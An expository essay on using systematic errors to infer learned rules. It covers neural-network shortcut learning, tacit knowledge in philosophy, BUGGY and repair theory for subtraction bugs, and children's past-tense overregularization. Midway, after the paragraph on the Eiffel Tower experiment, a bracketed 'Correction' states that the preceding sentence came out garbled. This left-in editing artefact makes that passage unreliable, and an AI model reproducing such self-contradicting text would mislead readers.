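# Systematic errors as evidence of the rules a model has actually learned

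## What does it mean to say that a model has learned a rule?

A systematic error is a kind of wrong answer that recurs across a definable class of inputs. Linguists, psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers have used such errors to work out what a learner has picked up from its examples, which may differ from what its teachers or designers intended. A familiar example is a young child saying "goed" for "went". The method is appealing for artificial neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, because engineers do not write the rules a network follows and cannot easily identify them after training.

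*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the 4,000 training images, half of each kind, every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The trained network labelled all of these images correctly, but at least three rules would have produced the same labels: go by shape, go by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The researchers then tested the network on 2,000 new images with the shapes placed anywhere on the canvas, and accuracy fell from 100% to 51.0%, which is about chance. They concluded that the network had gone by position.

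A star in the top left corner is a conflict item, an input on which two candidate rules give different answers. Here, the shape rule gives "star" and the position rule gives "moon". The 51% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that follows position will get about half of the scattered images right by luck, and so will a network that guesses. If the network is guessing, its errors could fall on any image, but if it follows position, they should fall on the stars in the moons' quarters and the moons in the stars' quarters.

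Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the same images. This kind of network passes the same small filters over every part of a picture and then averages the results, so the position of a shape has little effect on the output. It scored 100% on the scattered images too, so a network's design, as well as its data, helps determine which rule it learns. The perfect score doesn't establish which rule this network learned, however, because the shapes kept their sizes in the new test and a network that counted white pixels would have passed it just as well.

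### Training and generalization

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program feeds the network examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to those answers. For a large language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the word that comes next. Training doesn't include the reason an answer is right, so any weights that produce the right answers are acceptable.

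Generalization is how the network behaves on inputs it was not trained on. Developers usually check it by setting some examples aside at random before training and testing the network on those. This test can detect that a network has only memorized its training images, but it cannot detect the position rule, because the stars and moons in the test images are in the same quarters as in the training images.

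A model misgeneralizes when it applies to new inputs a rule that fitted the training data but is not the intended rule. The intended rule is whatever mapping from inputs to outputs the designers or, for a language, its speakers count as correct. That standard comes from outside the data. Nothing in the 4,000 images marks shape as the right feature to use. People happen to classify such pictures by shape, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution depends on who is judging.

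Two large models can also behave differently after similar training. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained language models to answer with archaic bird names. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 adopted a broad 19th-century persona, as if it had been trained on the period rather than on birds, while the open model Qwen3-8B showed no significant effect.

### Conforming to a rule, and having one

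"The network learned to go by position" could mean several things, some much stronger than others. The philosopher Martin Davies distinguished these meanings in 1990, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies his distinctions to language models.

The weakest claim is that the system conforms to the rule, meaning that its outputs are the ones the rule would give. Budding's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour so far fits both "pointy ears, cat; floppy ears, dog" and "slitted pupils, cat; round pupils, dog". A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule still fits, but Budding points out that this rule would only describe what the network does, not what inside the network makes the description fit. Some AI safety researchers are content with claims at this level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022)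 defines a system's goal by whether its behaviour is consistent with that goal, allows that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour, and does not require the model to represent a goal or have any desire to pursue it.

At the other extreme, the system stores the rule explicitly and looks it up. Cyc, a symbolic AI project that Budding cites, works from a knowledge base of statements, and an engineer with access can find the statement that led to an answer. Neural networks have no such knowledge base. Each weight typically affects many answers, and individual weights do not correspond to individual rules.

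Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The rule is not stated anywhere in the model, but a single internal cause produces the whole pattern of answers. The term comes from the study of language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that philosophers needed a word for what speakers have when they command a grammar but can rarely, if ever, say what they know. W. V. Quine raised a difficulty with this idea in 1970. Many different sets of rules fit what a speaker says, so if the speaker has not explicitly represented any of them, we need some other grounds for holding that one set rather than another guides the speech.

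In 1981 the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans addressed this question with a miniature language of ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has an entry for each name and each predicate, and a principle for combining them. The two theories agree about every sentence, and a speaker who understands all hundred conforms to both. Evans held that there is still a fact about which theory the speaker tacitly knows, because the speaker may have a separate disposition for each sentence or one for each word, with a single underlying state behind it. How the speaker gains and loses understanding is evidence of which is true. A speaker who loses a name should lose all ten of its sentences together if one state underlies its use, but could lose just one if each sentence has its own entry. The pattern of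 failures therefore bears on what causes the speaker's behaviour as well as on how to describe it.

Davies built this into a general test, which he called causal systematicity. A system passes if it contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" for a whole set of inputs and outputs that share a pattern. Budding illustrates the idea with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. In one version, every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, however worded, passes through a common component that leads to the answer "Paris". In another, the network has memorised each prompt and its answer separately. The two versions behave identically on those prompts, but changing the common component alters every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised pair alters only that answer.

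Some philosophers do not accept that tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) sets out arguments that it cannot be an ordinary state of mind such as a belief. It also presents three criticisms that Crispin Wright made of Evans's account, and Davies's replies on Evans's behalf. Whether one cause lies behind many of a network's answers does not depend on whether we call the result knowledge.

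Davies thought that it was false of neural networks, at least of those that spread each representation over many units. He argued that inputs with a common meaning need some common property that sends them all down the same causal path, and that these networks lack one. For example, "coffee" produces somewhat different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that this requirement is too strict. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar words, and this similarity may be enough to engage the same mechanism. Budding cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered weights in a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's answers changed for reworded prompts as well as the original, as we would expect if they had a common cause. Budding calls this evidence preliminary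 and grants that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take identical paths. This caution seems right, since the experiment concerns single facts, and a common cause would be harder to establish for a grammatical rule that covers thousands of words.

(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled and should read: "The experiment also concerns single facts, and a grammatical rule that covers thousands of words is a taller order.")

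"Learned rule" is best reserved for the regularity that produces a system's answers across a range of inputs, whether or not the system stores it as an explicit instruction. Saying that a system has learned a rule is a stronger claim than saying that its answers conform to one. In the case of the stars and moons, the test with scattered shapes directly supports the claim that the network's answers conform to a position rule. A single internal cause plausibly produces those answers in so small a network, but the test does not directly establish that.

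### Errors and slips

A model that breaks the intended rule may be applying another rule correctly. For example, a network that classifies by position and labels a top-left star "moon" has followed its own rule. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a related point with a street map of Toronto. A walker who lines up the map's compass rose the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it would be odd to conclude that the walker has no map. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes failures in which an agent loses its skills in a new setting from those in which it keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

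Language teachers faced the same problem long before. In *The Significance of Learner's Errors*, the applied linguist Pit Corder (1967) argued that a learner uses a definite system at every stage, though not yet the right one, and that the learner's errors are evidence of that system. Corder distinguished these errors from "mistakes", which Corder also called slips and which come from lapses of memory, tiredness or strong emotion. Native speakers often make slips too, and can usually correct them at once. Slips reveal nothing about what the learner knows, but a researcher can use the errors to reconstruct what Corder called the learner's transitional competence. Corder conceded that errors and slips are hard to tell apart.

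Competence is what a system knows or can compute, and performance is what it produces under particular conditions. A tired speaker can make grammatical errors even though their competence is intact.

Language models make something like slips. A model computes probabilities for the possible next words, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same question can get a right answer nine times and a wrong one the tenth. A confident error is a wrong answer to which the model assigns high probability, or which it repeats in nearly every sample. To point to a rule, confident errors must also form a pattern across inputs, since a model may have memorised a single falsehood that affects no other question.

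### The thesis and its rivals

The thesis examined here is that confident mistakes are the main evidence of the rules a model has learned. Corder credits an early version to Roger Brown and Colin Fraser, who wrote in 1964 that systematic errors are the best evidence that a child possesses rules for constructing sentences, because a child who speaks correctly may only be repeating something heard. Applied to neural networks, the argument is that a peculiar wrong answer, given confidently and repeatedly, has few possible explanations, while a right answer has too many to show which rule the model learned.

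One rival view holds that the evidence comes from the conflict item, an input on which two rules disagree. Either answer counts against one of the rules, and that answer may well be correct. The convolutional network's success with scattered shapes ruled out the position rule as surely as the other network's failure pointed to it.

Others doubt that behaviour of any kind is enough to show that a model has learned a particular rule. Budding holds that systems that behave alike can differ in their causal structure, and that interventions inside the model are a way to tell them apart. A model may also be following no rule at all. Yetman reports that some people regard language models as little more than look-up tables with an element of chance, but argues that internal representations drive at least some of their behaviour.

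A more radical position is that the patterns exist but rules do not explain them. According to *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the standard connectionist account, due to Paul Smolensky, holds that a theory of competence describes an idealized part of a network's behaviour, but that embodying the theory, explicitly or tacitly, is not why the network behaves as it does. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" account, in which one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody the theory.

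A last objection comes from the distinction between competence and performance. A model may be able to compute the right answer but give a wrong one because of how the question is worded or the form the reply must take. Its mistakes, even if systematic, would then be a poor guide to what it has learned.

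## Why might a wrong answer say more than a right one?

A right answer doesn't show which rule a learner follows, because too many rules lead to it. But suppose a researcher proposes a faulty rule and works out what wrong answer it would give, and the learner then gives exactly that answer. Most questions have a great many wrong answers, so chance is a poor explanation for the match.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an answer favors one hypothesis about the learner over another. It is the probability of the answer under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If the ratio is 1, the answer does not help us choose between them. If it is 100, we should multiply our prior odds on the first hypothesis over the second by 100.

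### A worked example

A pupil works out 80 − 27 and writes 67 instead of 53. One faulty rule that gives 67 is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, so that 0 − 7 becomes 7 and 8 − 2 is 6. Another is that zero minus a digit is that digit. Pupils with this zero rule borrow correctly elsewhere, but for 0 − 7 they write 7 and leave the 8 unchanged. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) list both rules among the errors they had found in children's subtraction, and they illustrate the zero rule with 80 − 27 = 67.

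The pupil may also know how to subtract and have made a slip. Assume that pupils carry out their rule correctly, whatever it is, 95% of the time, and that a slip is equally likely to produce any of the 99 wrong answers from 0 to 99. A pupil with either faulty rule then writes 67 with a probability of 0.95. A pupil with the correct rule writes it with a probability of 0.05/99, or about 1 in 2,000. The likelihood ratio is

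0.95 / (0.05/99) = 1,881.

This single answer is 1,881 times as likely under either faulty rule as it is from a slip. If the odds had been 99 to 1 that the pupil had the correct rule rather than the smaller-from-larger rule, they would now be 19 to 1 in favour of the smaller-from-larger rule.

But the answer doesn't show which of the two faulty rules a pupil is using, since both give 67 with the same probability. The difference matters to a teacher, because a pupil using one rule never borrows, while a pupil using the other goes wrong only when the top number contains a zero.

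The teacher could next set 82 − 27. The smaller-from-larger rule gives 65. The zero rule does not apply here, so a pupil who has it borrows as usual and gets the correct answer, 55. That answer would favour the zero rule over the smaller-from-larger rule by the same 1,881 to 1. Brown and VanLehn's list contains a third rule that fits 67, which is to write N for 0 − N and to write zero in any other column that calls for borrowing. It gives 60 here, so each of the three rules gives a different answer.

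### If slips are not evenly spread

The figure of 1,881 depends heavily on the assumption that slips are spread evenly over the wrong answers, which real slips are not. A pupil who borrows but forgets to reduce the 8 will write 63, and one who misremembers 10 − 7 as 4 will write 54, but hardly anyone will write 12. The answer 67 is also an easy slip to make, because a pupil who knows how to borrow may, in a hurry, read 0 − 7 as 7 − 0.

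If a fifth of all slips on this question produce 67, the ratio falls from 1,881 to 95. If every slip produces 67, it falls to 19 (0.95/0.05). It can fall further if slips are more common. If a tired pupil slips 30% of the time and half of those slips produce 67, the ratio is 0.70/0.15, or about 4.7.

Asking more questions can strengthen the evidence. Two answers that each favour a faulty rule by 19 to 1 together favour it by 361 to 1, but only if a slip on one question does not make the same slip more likely on the next. This condition may not hold, since a tired pupil who misreads one column may well misread another.

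A wrong answer can also be stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. The network that sorted stars from moons had only two labels to choose from, so it had only one way to be wrong. If it follows position 95% of the time, it will label a top-left star "moon" with a probability of 0.95, while a network that guesses will do so half the time. Each such error favours position over guessing by only 1.9 to 1, and ten of them favour it by about 600 to 1. A language model that can write any number or word is more like the pupil, and a single peculiar answer from it can be much stronger evidence.

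### Right answers that count

The subtraction example supports the main objection to treating mistakes as special, which is that the evidence comes from conflict items, whether the answers are right or wrong. 80 − 27 was useful because the correct rule and the faulty rules give different answers, and 82 − 27 because the two faulty rules give different answers from each other. A researcher can pick out such questions before anyone answers them. If the pupil had written 53 for 80 − 27, that right answer would have counted 1,881 to 1 against both faulty rules. On 58 − 23, which needs no borrowing, all the rules give 35, so the answer favours none of them.

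Some researchers now design tests around conflict items, questions on which different rules give different answers. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) deals with algebra in the middle years of school, where one wrong answer often fits several faulty rules. It proposes that the teacher then follow up with a conflict item for those rules. AI researchers have built test sets of such items, among them HANS, which checks whether language models judge by grammar or by shared words. *Probe Before You Preach* warns that even a successful follow-up does not establish that the pupil reasons by the rule. In the terms Budding takes from Davies, the pupil's answers conform to the rule, but something else may produce them.

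A whole set of answers, right and wrong, can be better evidence than any one mistake. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI teaching systems, includes an invented pupil who answers eight subtraction questions. The smaller-from-larger rule reproduces all eight answers, including correct answers to the two questions that need no borrowing. The benchmark counts these two as positive evidence for the rule. They don't distinguish it from the correct rule, which gives the same two answers, but they are evidence against carelessness. If two right answers fell at random among the eight questions, the chance of their falling on exactly those two would be 1 in 28. They are also strong evidence against another rule on Brown and VanLehn's list, which is to borrow in every column whether or not it is necessary.

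Only a wrong answer can show that a learner has some rule other than the intended one, because a right answer always fits the intended rule. The pupil's answer of 55 for 82 − 27 ruled out smaller-from-larger, but only the earlier 67 had counted against the correct rule. Researchers also get their hypotheses from errors. It is hard to imagine anyone thinking up "zero minus a digit is that digit" without having seen a child make that mistake. Once researchers have the hypothesis, though, they can test it just as well with questions it predicts the pupil will get right.

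### Looking only at the errors

A researcher who studies only mistakes can also be badly misled. Suppose a pupil does twenty subtractions that need borrowing and gets six wrong, each time with the answer that smaller-from-larger would give. The rule fits every mistake, but it would give a wrong answer to all twenty questions, and the pupil borrowed correctly in fourteen. On the assumptions above, each of those fourteen right answers counts against the rule as much as each error counts for it, so the correct rule is much better supported.

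The correct rule does not fit well either, because six slips of the same kind would be very unlikely if slips were evenly spread. The pupil may be prone to one kind of slip, or may be switching between two procedures. Nobody could tell this from the six errors alone. A collection of strange answers from a language model has the same weakness if it leaves out similar questions the model got right. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* (2026) argues for using errors to compare how people and AI systems process information, but warns that comparing errors alone could give only a partial picture.

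*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher had thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. The researchers thought so too at first. Then they noticed his answers contained too many ones. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and forgot the units digit. Given 2975 + 1828, he wrote 3191. Working from the right, 5 + 8 is 13, so he wrote 1; 7 + 2 is 9; 9 + 8 is 17, so he wrote 1 again; and 2 + 1 is 3. The sum came from a word problem, and his teacher, who saw only the final answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

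The same boy added 17 and 8 correctly, although his rule should have given 11. Brown and colleagues suggested that he did small sums in a completely different way, possibly by counting on his fingers. This is plausible, and it is a finding about the rule because it limits the rule to longer sums. But it is also an extra assumption, which they added to keep the rule despite an answer that did not fit it.

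### BUGGY and its catalogue

The 1977 report came out of work on BUGGY, a computer system that Brown and Burton described more fully in a 1978 paper. In their experience, pupils were "remarkably able procedure followers" who often followed the wrong procedure. They disagreed with the common view among teachers that pupils get sums wrong because they are bad at following procedures. BUGGY represented a skill such as subtraction as a network of smaller procedures. To model a pupil, they changed part of the correct version, for example by removing a step, and ran the result to see what answers it gave. They called these faulty variations bugs. BUGGY was also a game in which student teachers practised working out a bug from its answers. Burton later wrote DEBUGGY, a program that automatically searched pupils' tests for bugs.

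Brown and VanLehn said that a pupil had a bug only if it generated the pupil's answers to an entire test, digit by digit, and argued that this left very little chance that the errors were random. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, explains that saying a pupil "has trouble with borrowing from zero" predicts which questions the pupil will miss, while a bug also predicts what the pupil will write. One pupil skipped over zeros when borrowing. This bug predicted 98 for 305 − 117, where the right answer is 188, and the correct 198 for 315 − 117.

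The pupil in VanLehn's example also wrote 24 for 34 − 14, which the bug did not predict. VanLehn explained this with a second bug that made the pupil write 4 for 4 − 4. The explanation is reasonable because pupils often have more than one bug at a time, but allowing a second bug gives the researcher more freedom to find a match. Orey (1987), in *Error Patterns*, reports that the DEBUGGY library came from the answers of 1,325 pupils to a 15-item test and contained 110 single bugs and 20 compound ones.

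The size of the library affects the likelihood argument, because the figure of 1,881 to 1 applies only to a rule chosen before seeing the answer. Suppose that a pupil is as likely as not to have one of the 110 single bugs, and that all of them are equally likely. Then the odds that an answer fitting one of them came from that bug rather than a slip are 1,881/110, or about 17 to 1. If we allow any pair of the 110, there are 5,995 combinations, and one answer is no longer enough to make any of them more likely than a slip. So it mattered that a bug had to fit the whole test. Brown and VanLehn acknowledged the catalogue's flexibility, calling it "ad hoc (by design!)" because they had described the bugs in the most open-ended language they could find.

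Even with this freedom, many pupils did not fit. According to *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, programs written to diagnose subtraction errors, including BUGGY's successors and competitors, failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Those children may still have been following rules. Some may have had a bug missing from the library, and others may have made too many slips for any bug to match. Orey points out that some may have changed their procedure during the test, because children learn as they practise, and that a program that expects one procedure throughout will classify such a child as inconsistent.

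Orey also compared the method with interviews designed to find out what five eight-year-olds, chosen for their error patterns, understood about subtraction. The interview results had no clear connection with the error patterns. Five children are too few to settle much, but the comparison supports the view that BUGGY measured only how a child handled the written procedure.

The approach worked less well in language arts, a less orderly subject. *Diagnosing students' errors from their response selections in language arts* (Webb, Herman and Cabello, 1985) used a multiple-choice test of pronouns in which each wrong option was meant to indicate a particular misconception. Pupils did not choose consistently on matched questions, and their explanations did not help, so the researchers could not diagnose specific errors from the answers. Subtraction may be an unusually favourable case because the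 procedure has definite steps. VanLehn also chose to study arithmetic partly because its procedures mean very little to most children, who bring few other ideas to them.

### Repair theory

BUGGY could describe a pupil's bug but could not explain where it came from. VanLehn wrote in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* (1985) that bugs are "only a notation for systematic errors and not an explanation". Brown and VanLehn tried to explain them with repair theory. They began with the correct subtraction procedure, written as a set of rules, and deleted one rule. The incomplete procedure works until it calls for a step that the pupil cannot carry out, which they called an impasse. They proposed that the pupil then improvises a repair and carries on, whereas a computer program would stop.

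For example, if we delete the rule for when to borrow, a pupil doing 80 − 27 gets stuck at 0 − 7. One repair is to swap the digits, which gives 67 and is the smaller-from-larger bug. Another is to reason that taking seven from nothing leaves nothing, which gives 60. The pupil could also skip the column or give up on the question. Brown and VanLehn had found pupils who did each of these. Since any repair should be possible at any impasse, the theory could predict bugs that nobody had seen. To stop it from predicting too many bugs, Brown and VanLehn added checks that a pupil might apply, such as making sure the answer has no gap in the middle.

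The theory generated 33 procedures. At its first test, in September 1979, 16 of these were known bugs, and by December the number had risen to 21. Another ten had not yet been observed, one was the correct procedure, and one was so absurd that the authors did not believe any child would use it. The five new discoveries are good evidence for the theory because the predictions came first. But the catalogue then contained 89 bugs, so the theory left 68 unexplained.

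The zero rule from the worked example was one of these. A pupil who has it knows how to borrow, so deleting a rule does not produce the impasse at the right place. Brown and VanLehn could raise the number of bugs explained to 43 by adding a list of conditions that would interrupt the procedure, such as a zero on top. They left this extension out of the theory because they had chosen the conditions to fit the data. They tentatively suggested that the zero rule might arise when a child discovers that you can't borrow *from* a zero and wrongly concludes that you can't borrow *into* one either.

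### Bugs that come and go

Repair theory also predicts that a pupil's bugs can change from one test to the next. A pupil who improvises a repair during a test may forget it afterwards but still have the same gap in the procedure, and so may hit the same impasse on the next test and improvise something else. Brown and VanLehn called this bug migration. For example, a child who has not learned to borrow across a zero might work out 404 − 187 by adding ten to the units column without taking anything from another column, which gives 227, or by skipping the zero and borrowing from the 4, which gives 127. The right answer is 217. The theory predicts that the child may write 227 one day and 127 a few days later. It does not predict a move to 317, the answer of a child who changes the zero to a nine and stops there, because that bug most likely comes from a different gap and involves no impasse.

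In 1980 the evidence for migration was anecdotal. VanLehn's 1985 report states that a 1982 study confirmed that bugs appeared and disappeared over short periods, often with no teaching in between and sometimes within a single session. *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education Ideas and Implications* (1982), an early summary of Brown and Burton's work, notes that they had borrowed the word "bug" from programming with all its connotations. One connotation is permanence, since a bug in a program stays until someone removes it. Brown and VanLehn admit that they first reacted to the signs of migration with "shock and disbelief".

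Bug migration, in which a child's systematic errors change from one test to the next, weakens the inference from errors to learned rules, even when the errors on each test are perfectly systematic. A child who writes 67 for 80 − 27, and makes the same kind of error throughout the test, has followed a rule that day. But the child may have invented the rule that day to get around a gap in their knowledge, and the gap is what lasts. To find it, a researcher would have to compare the child's errors across several tests and look for what the different bugs have in common. Multiplying likelihood ratios from tests a week apart would be a mistake, because it assumes that one rule produced all the answers.

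*MalruleLib* (2026), which turns faulty procedures from this literature into programs for testing language models, reports as a key finding of the field that misconceptions are remarkably stable and resist correction. One example is the belief that 0.29 is greater than 0.3 because 29 is greater than 3. Accounts that describe pupils' errors as unstable may concern a different kind of error, since a belief about how decimals work could well last longer than a makeshift way of getting past a zero in subtraction. But some makeshift repairs do last. Brown and VanLehn found pupils who had the same subtraction bug several months apart.

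## What did children's "goed" and "comed" show about rules?

Young children's errors in speech are as systematic as their errors in subtraction, though nobody has taught them a procedure for speaking. Most English verbs form the past tense by adding -ed, but about 180 have an irregular past, such as "went" or "came". At two or three, many children start to say "goed" and "comed". Linguists call this overregularization, because the child applies the regular pattern to irregular verbs.

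The errors seemed decisive because children could hardly have copied them. Marcus (1996) notes in *Why do children say "breaked"?* that parents almost never overregularize, so a child who says "breaked" must be doing more than imitating. Children may hear such forms from playmates, but that doesn't explain where the playmates got them. Children also add -ed to verbs they invent. *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990) lists "broomed", "speeched" and "by-ed", which one child used for "went by".

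Correction by adults doesn't explain the errors either. When a boy called Abe told his father "I writed on it", his father went on talking about the paper. Another child kept saying "holded" after an adult had twice used "held" in questions. Linguists and psychologists came to use overregularization as a standard argument that children acquire rules rather than learning language only by rote and reinforcement.

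### Berko's invented words

Correct answers can also be evidence against imitation. In 1958 Jean Berko tested children with made-up words, and many experimenters have since done the same. In one example from Marcus and colleagues, an adult tells the child about a man who likes to "rick" and did the same thing yesterday, then leaves the child to finish "Yesterday he ...". Children readily say "ricked".

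The child has never heard "ricked", so a child who could only repeat remembered forms would have no answer. This makes "rick" a conflict item, and the answer that counts against rote learning, "ricked", is also the correct one.

A child who says "ricked" or "comed" is extending a pattern, but the errors alone don't show how. The child might apply a general rule to any verb, or might say "ricked" by analogy with "kicked" and "licked". Marcus accepts that overextending a pattern doesn't prove the child has a rule, since David Rumelhart and James McClelland had built a neural network that made similar errors without explicit rules. Researchers therefore looked more closely at how often children make these errors and with which verbs.

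### Counting the correct forms too

According to many textbooks, a child first says "came", then switches to "comed", and later returns to "came". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning because a graph of the child's accuracy falls and then rises. Marcus and colleagues found that few investigators had measured how far accuracy falls. Most had reported the errors without counting the correct irregular forms, so they could not tell whether the errors were common or just easy to notice.

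The researchers searched transcripts of the spontaneous speech of 69 children and found 11,514 past-tense forms of irregular verbs. They calculated the error rate by dividing the number of overregularizations by the total number of these forms. They did not count "Yesterday I come", because a child who leaves out the past tense has not chosen between "came" and "comed". Among the 25 children with individual transcripts, the median rate was 2.5%, and only three exceeded 8%. Abe had by far the highest rate, 23%, and produced 511 of the 804 errors in the whole collection.

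When the researchers followed four children month by month, they found no short stage in which a child nearly always said "comed". A low average error rate alone could not rule out such a stage, because a child who got 96% of forms wrong for one month and none wrong in 28 others would average only 3.3%.

| Child | Irregular past forms | Errors | Overall rate | Rate in worst month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
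| Adam | 2,823 | 49 | 2% | 6% |
| Sarah | 2,057 | 64 | 3% | 12% |
| Eve | 326 | 24 | 7% | 21% |
| Abe | 2,187 | 511 | 23% | 50% |

The errors appeared alongside the correct forms. Abe said that "Daddy comed" and, a moment later, that a doctor "came". In 91 cases he used both the right and the wrong past tense of the same verb in a single recording. The errors also lasted a long time. The first verb that Adam overregularized was "feel", shortly before he turned three, and he got it wrong again in his last recording, at five.

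Experiments had produced much higher rates. Stan Kuczaj, who was Abe's father and studied his speech, found that five- and six-year-olds overregularized 49% of the time when asked to complete sentences. Marcus and colleagues suspected that the task was partly responsible, because the experimenter says "swing" just before the child has to produce "swung". They checked this with the 91 cases in which Abe had used both forms. An adult had said the plain verb earlier in the conversation before 10.4% of his errors and 4.4% of his correct forms. The difference is in the expected direction but barely significant. If they are right, the same child would make more of these errors in a test than in conversation.

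### A very shallow U

The transcripts of five children began early enough to include speech from before the first error, and all five had already used some irregular forms correctly. This could have been luck, since a child with a constant but low error rate will often produce a long run of correct forms. If the error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance that the first n forms are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ.

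Adam produced 424 correct forms before his first error. With his overall error rate of 1.8%, the chance of such a run is about 6 in 10,000. For Sarah, who produced 253, it is about 4 in 10,000. Eve produced only eight, and a run of that length would occur by chance more than half the time. The results for the other two children were also inconclusive. So there is good evidence of a decline in accuracy for two of the five children.

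Even that depends on the utterances being independent. Marcus and colleagues write that the probabilities would stay very small if consecutive utterances came in perfectly matched pairs or even threes. But matched threes would leave only a third as many independent chances to make an error, raising the probabilities to roughly 8% for Adam and 7% for Sarah. Children do repeat themselves, so the evidence for the first half of the U is somewhat weaker than it looks.

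The decline was also small, from no errors to two or three in a hundred, but it affected verbs that the children had already used correctly. Adam had earlier used the correct form of 15 of the 23 verbs he overregularized.

*Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), a longer study by the same group, covers 83 children and 11,521 forms. That is 14 more children but only seven more forms than in the 1990 study, and the median error rate is the same, 2.5%. More importantly, the researchers changed their account of when the errors begin. In 1990 they linked the first errors to when children stop leaving irregular verbs unmarked, as in "Yesterday I come", but in 1992 they linked them to when children start marking regular verbs reliably and stop saying "Yesterday I walk".

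The later version is better evidence about a rule for adding -ed, and it fits Eve better. In the two months before her first error, she supplied irregular past forms 100% and 75% of the time. But Marcus reports that she marked regular verbs only 11% of the time before the errors began, and 66% afterwards. The rate rose from 8% to 73% for Adam and from 44% to 85% for Sarah.

### Why a child who knows "came" might say "comed"

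Marcus and colleagues explained the low error rate with two processes, memory and a rule. A child who wants to describe a past event searches memory for the past tense of "come". Finding "came" blocks the rule, and the child says "came". If the search fails on that occasion, the rule adds -ed and produces "comed". A younger child who has not yet learned the rule will say "come" instead. Each time the child hears "came", the memory becomes stronger, so the errors gradually disappear without anyone correcting them.

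Adults also overregularize verbs they seldom hear. The past tense of "shend", an old verb meaning to shame, is "shent", but most people would guess "shended". According to Marcus, the rate of overregularization falls from 4.2% in preschool children to 2.5% in first grade and 1% in fourth grade, and adults overregularize about once in 25,000 opportunities. The adult figure is a rough estimate from a collection of speech errors, but we would expect a gradual decline if memory improves with practice.

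The account also predicts more errors on verbs that children hear less often. The researchers checked this in 18 children besides Abe, and every child tended to make fewer errors on verbs whose past tense parents used more. The average correlation was −0.33, and Abe's was −0.45. *When regularization gets it wrong* (2018) also attributes children's simplifications to difficulty retrieving what they have heard, because the children in that study simplified only when they had to produce language.

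Children's judgements suggest that they know the right forms even when they don't use them. Kuczaj had puppets say correct and incorrect past tenses and asked children whether a puppet had said something silly. The children accepted up to 89% of forms like "comed", depending on the condition, perhaps because they were reluctant to criticise a puppet. Marcus and colleagues therefore compared how often children accepted or chose the right and wrong forms, and found that the children favoured the right ones in 14 of 15 comparisons.

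If this account is correct, "comed" is a slip in Corder's sense, because the child knows "came" but has momentarily failed to remember it. Unlike the slips Corder dismissed, these would reveal a good deal about what the child has learned, because they nearly always take the same form. A failure of memory does not explain why the child adds -ed rather than using some other past-tense pattern. Over-irregularizations such as "brang", in which a child applies an irregular pattern to a verb that doesn't take it, were very rare in the transcripts.

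Forms such as "ated" and "wented", which made up 117 of the 804 errors, are harder to explain. A child who says "ated" has evidently retrieved "ate", which should have blocked the rule. Marcus and colleagues suggest that the child sometimes retrieves "ate" without the information that it is a past tense, and so treats it as a plain verb and adds "-ed". This is possible, but it requires a second kind of memory failure. That kind would at least be less common, since Hein (2023) also found more errors like "eated" than like "ated" in another study of children's recorded speech.

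### Maratsos's reply

The psychologist Michael Maratsos agreed that overall error rates were low, but argued in *More overregularizations after all* (2000) that these low rates did not support blocking. He argued instead that a child who knows both "came" and the -ed pattern at first accepts both "came" and "comed" as past tenses of "come". "Came" gradually replaces "comed" because it is the only form the child hears. Until then, on his account, "comed" is part of the child's grammar and not a lapse of memory.

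Maratsos showed that this need not produce a high error rate in recordings, because they capture only 1–2% of what a child says. Suppose a child starts by choosing "comed" half the time, and this falls steadily to zero over the first 50 times the child hears "came". The error rate during this period averages 25%. If the recordings capture 2% of the child's speech and contain the verb ten times in 100 weeks, the child has used it about 500 times, or five times a week. If the child also hears "came" five times a week, the period of errors lasts ten weeks, and the recordings will contain about one use from it. That use has a 25% chance of being an error, so the expected error rate across all ten recorded uses is 2.5%.

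That rate is the same as Marcus and colleagues' median, but the match is a coincidence that comes from using round numbers. For a verb that appears 100 times in the recordings, the competition lasts only a week and the expected rate is 0.25%. Maratsos's estimates for all but the rarest verbs ranged from about 0% to 4%. Blocking also predicts low rates for these verbs, so finding low rates doesn't show which account is right.

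Pooling the verbs lowers the overall error rate further, because a few common verbs account for most of the forms. In the 1990 figures for Abe, "say" appears 280 times with three errors. Forty other verbs appear fewer than ten times each, about 150 forms in total, and nearly 60% of those forms are wrong. Pooling these verbs with "say" gives an error rate of about 21%, which is much higher than the rate for "say" and much lower than the rate for the others. Abe's overall rate was 23%, but he got his median verb wrong half the time.

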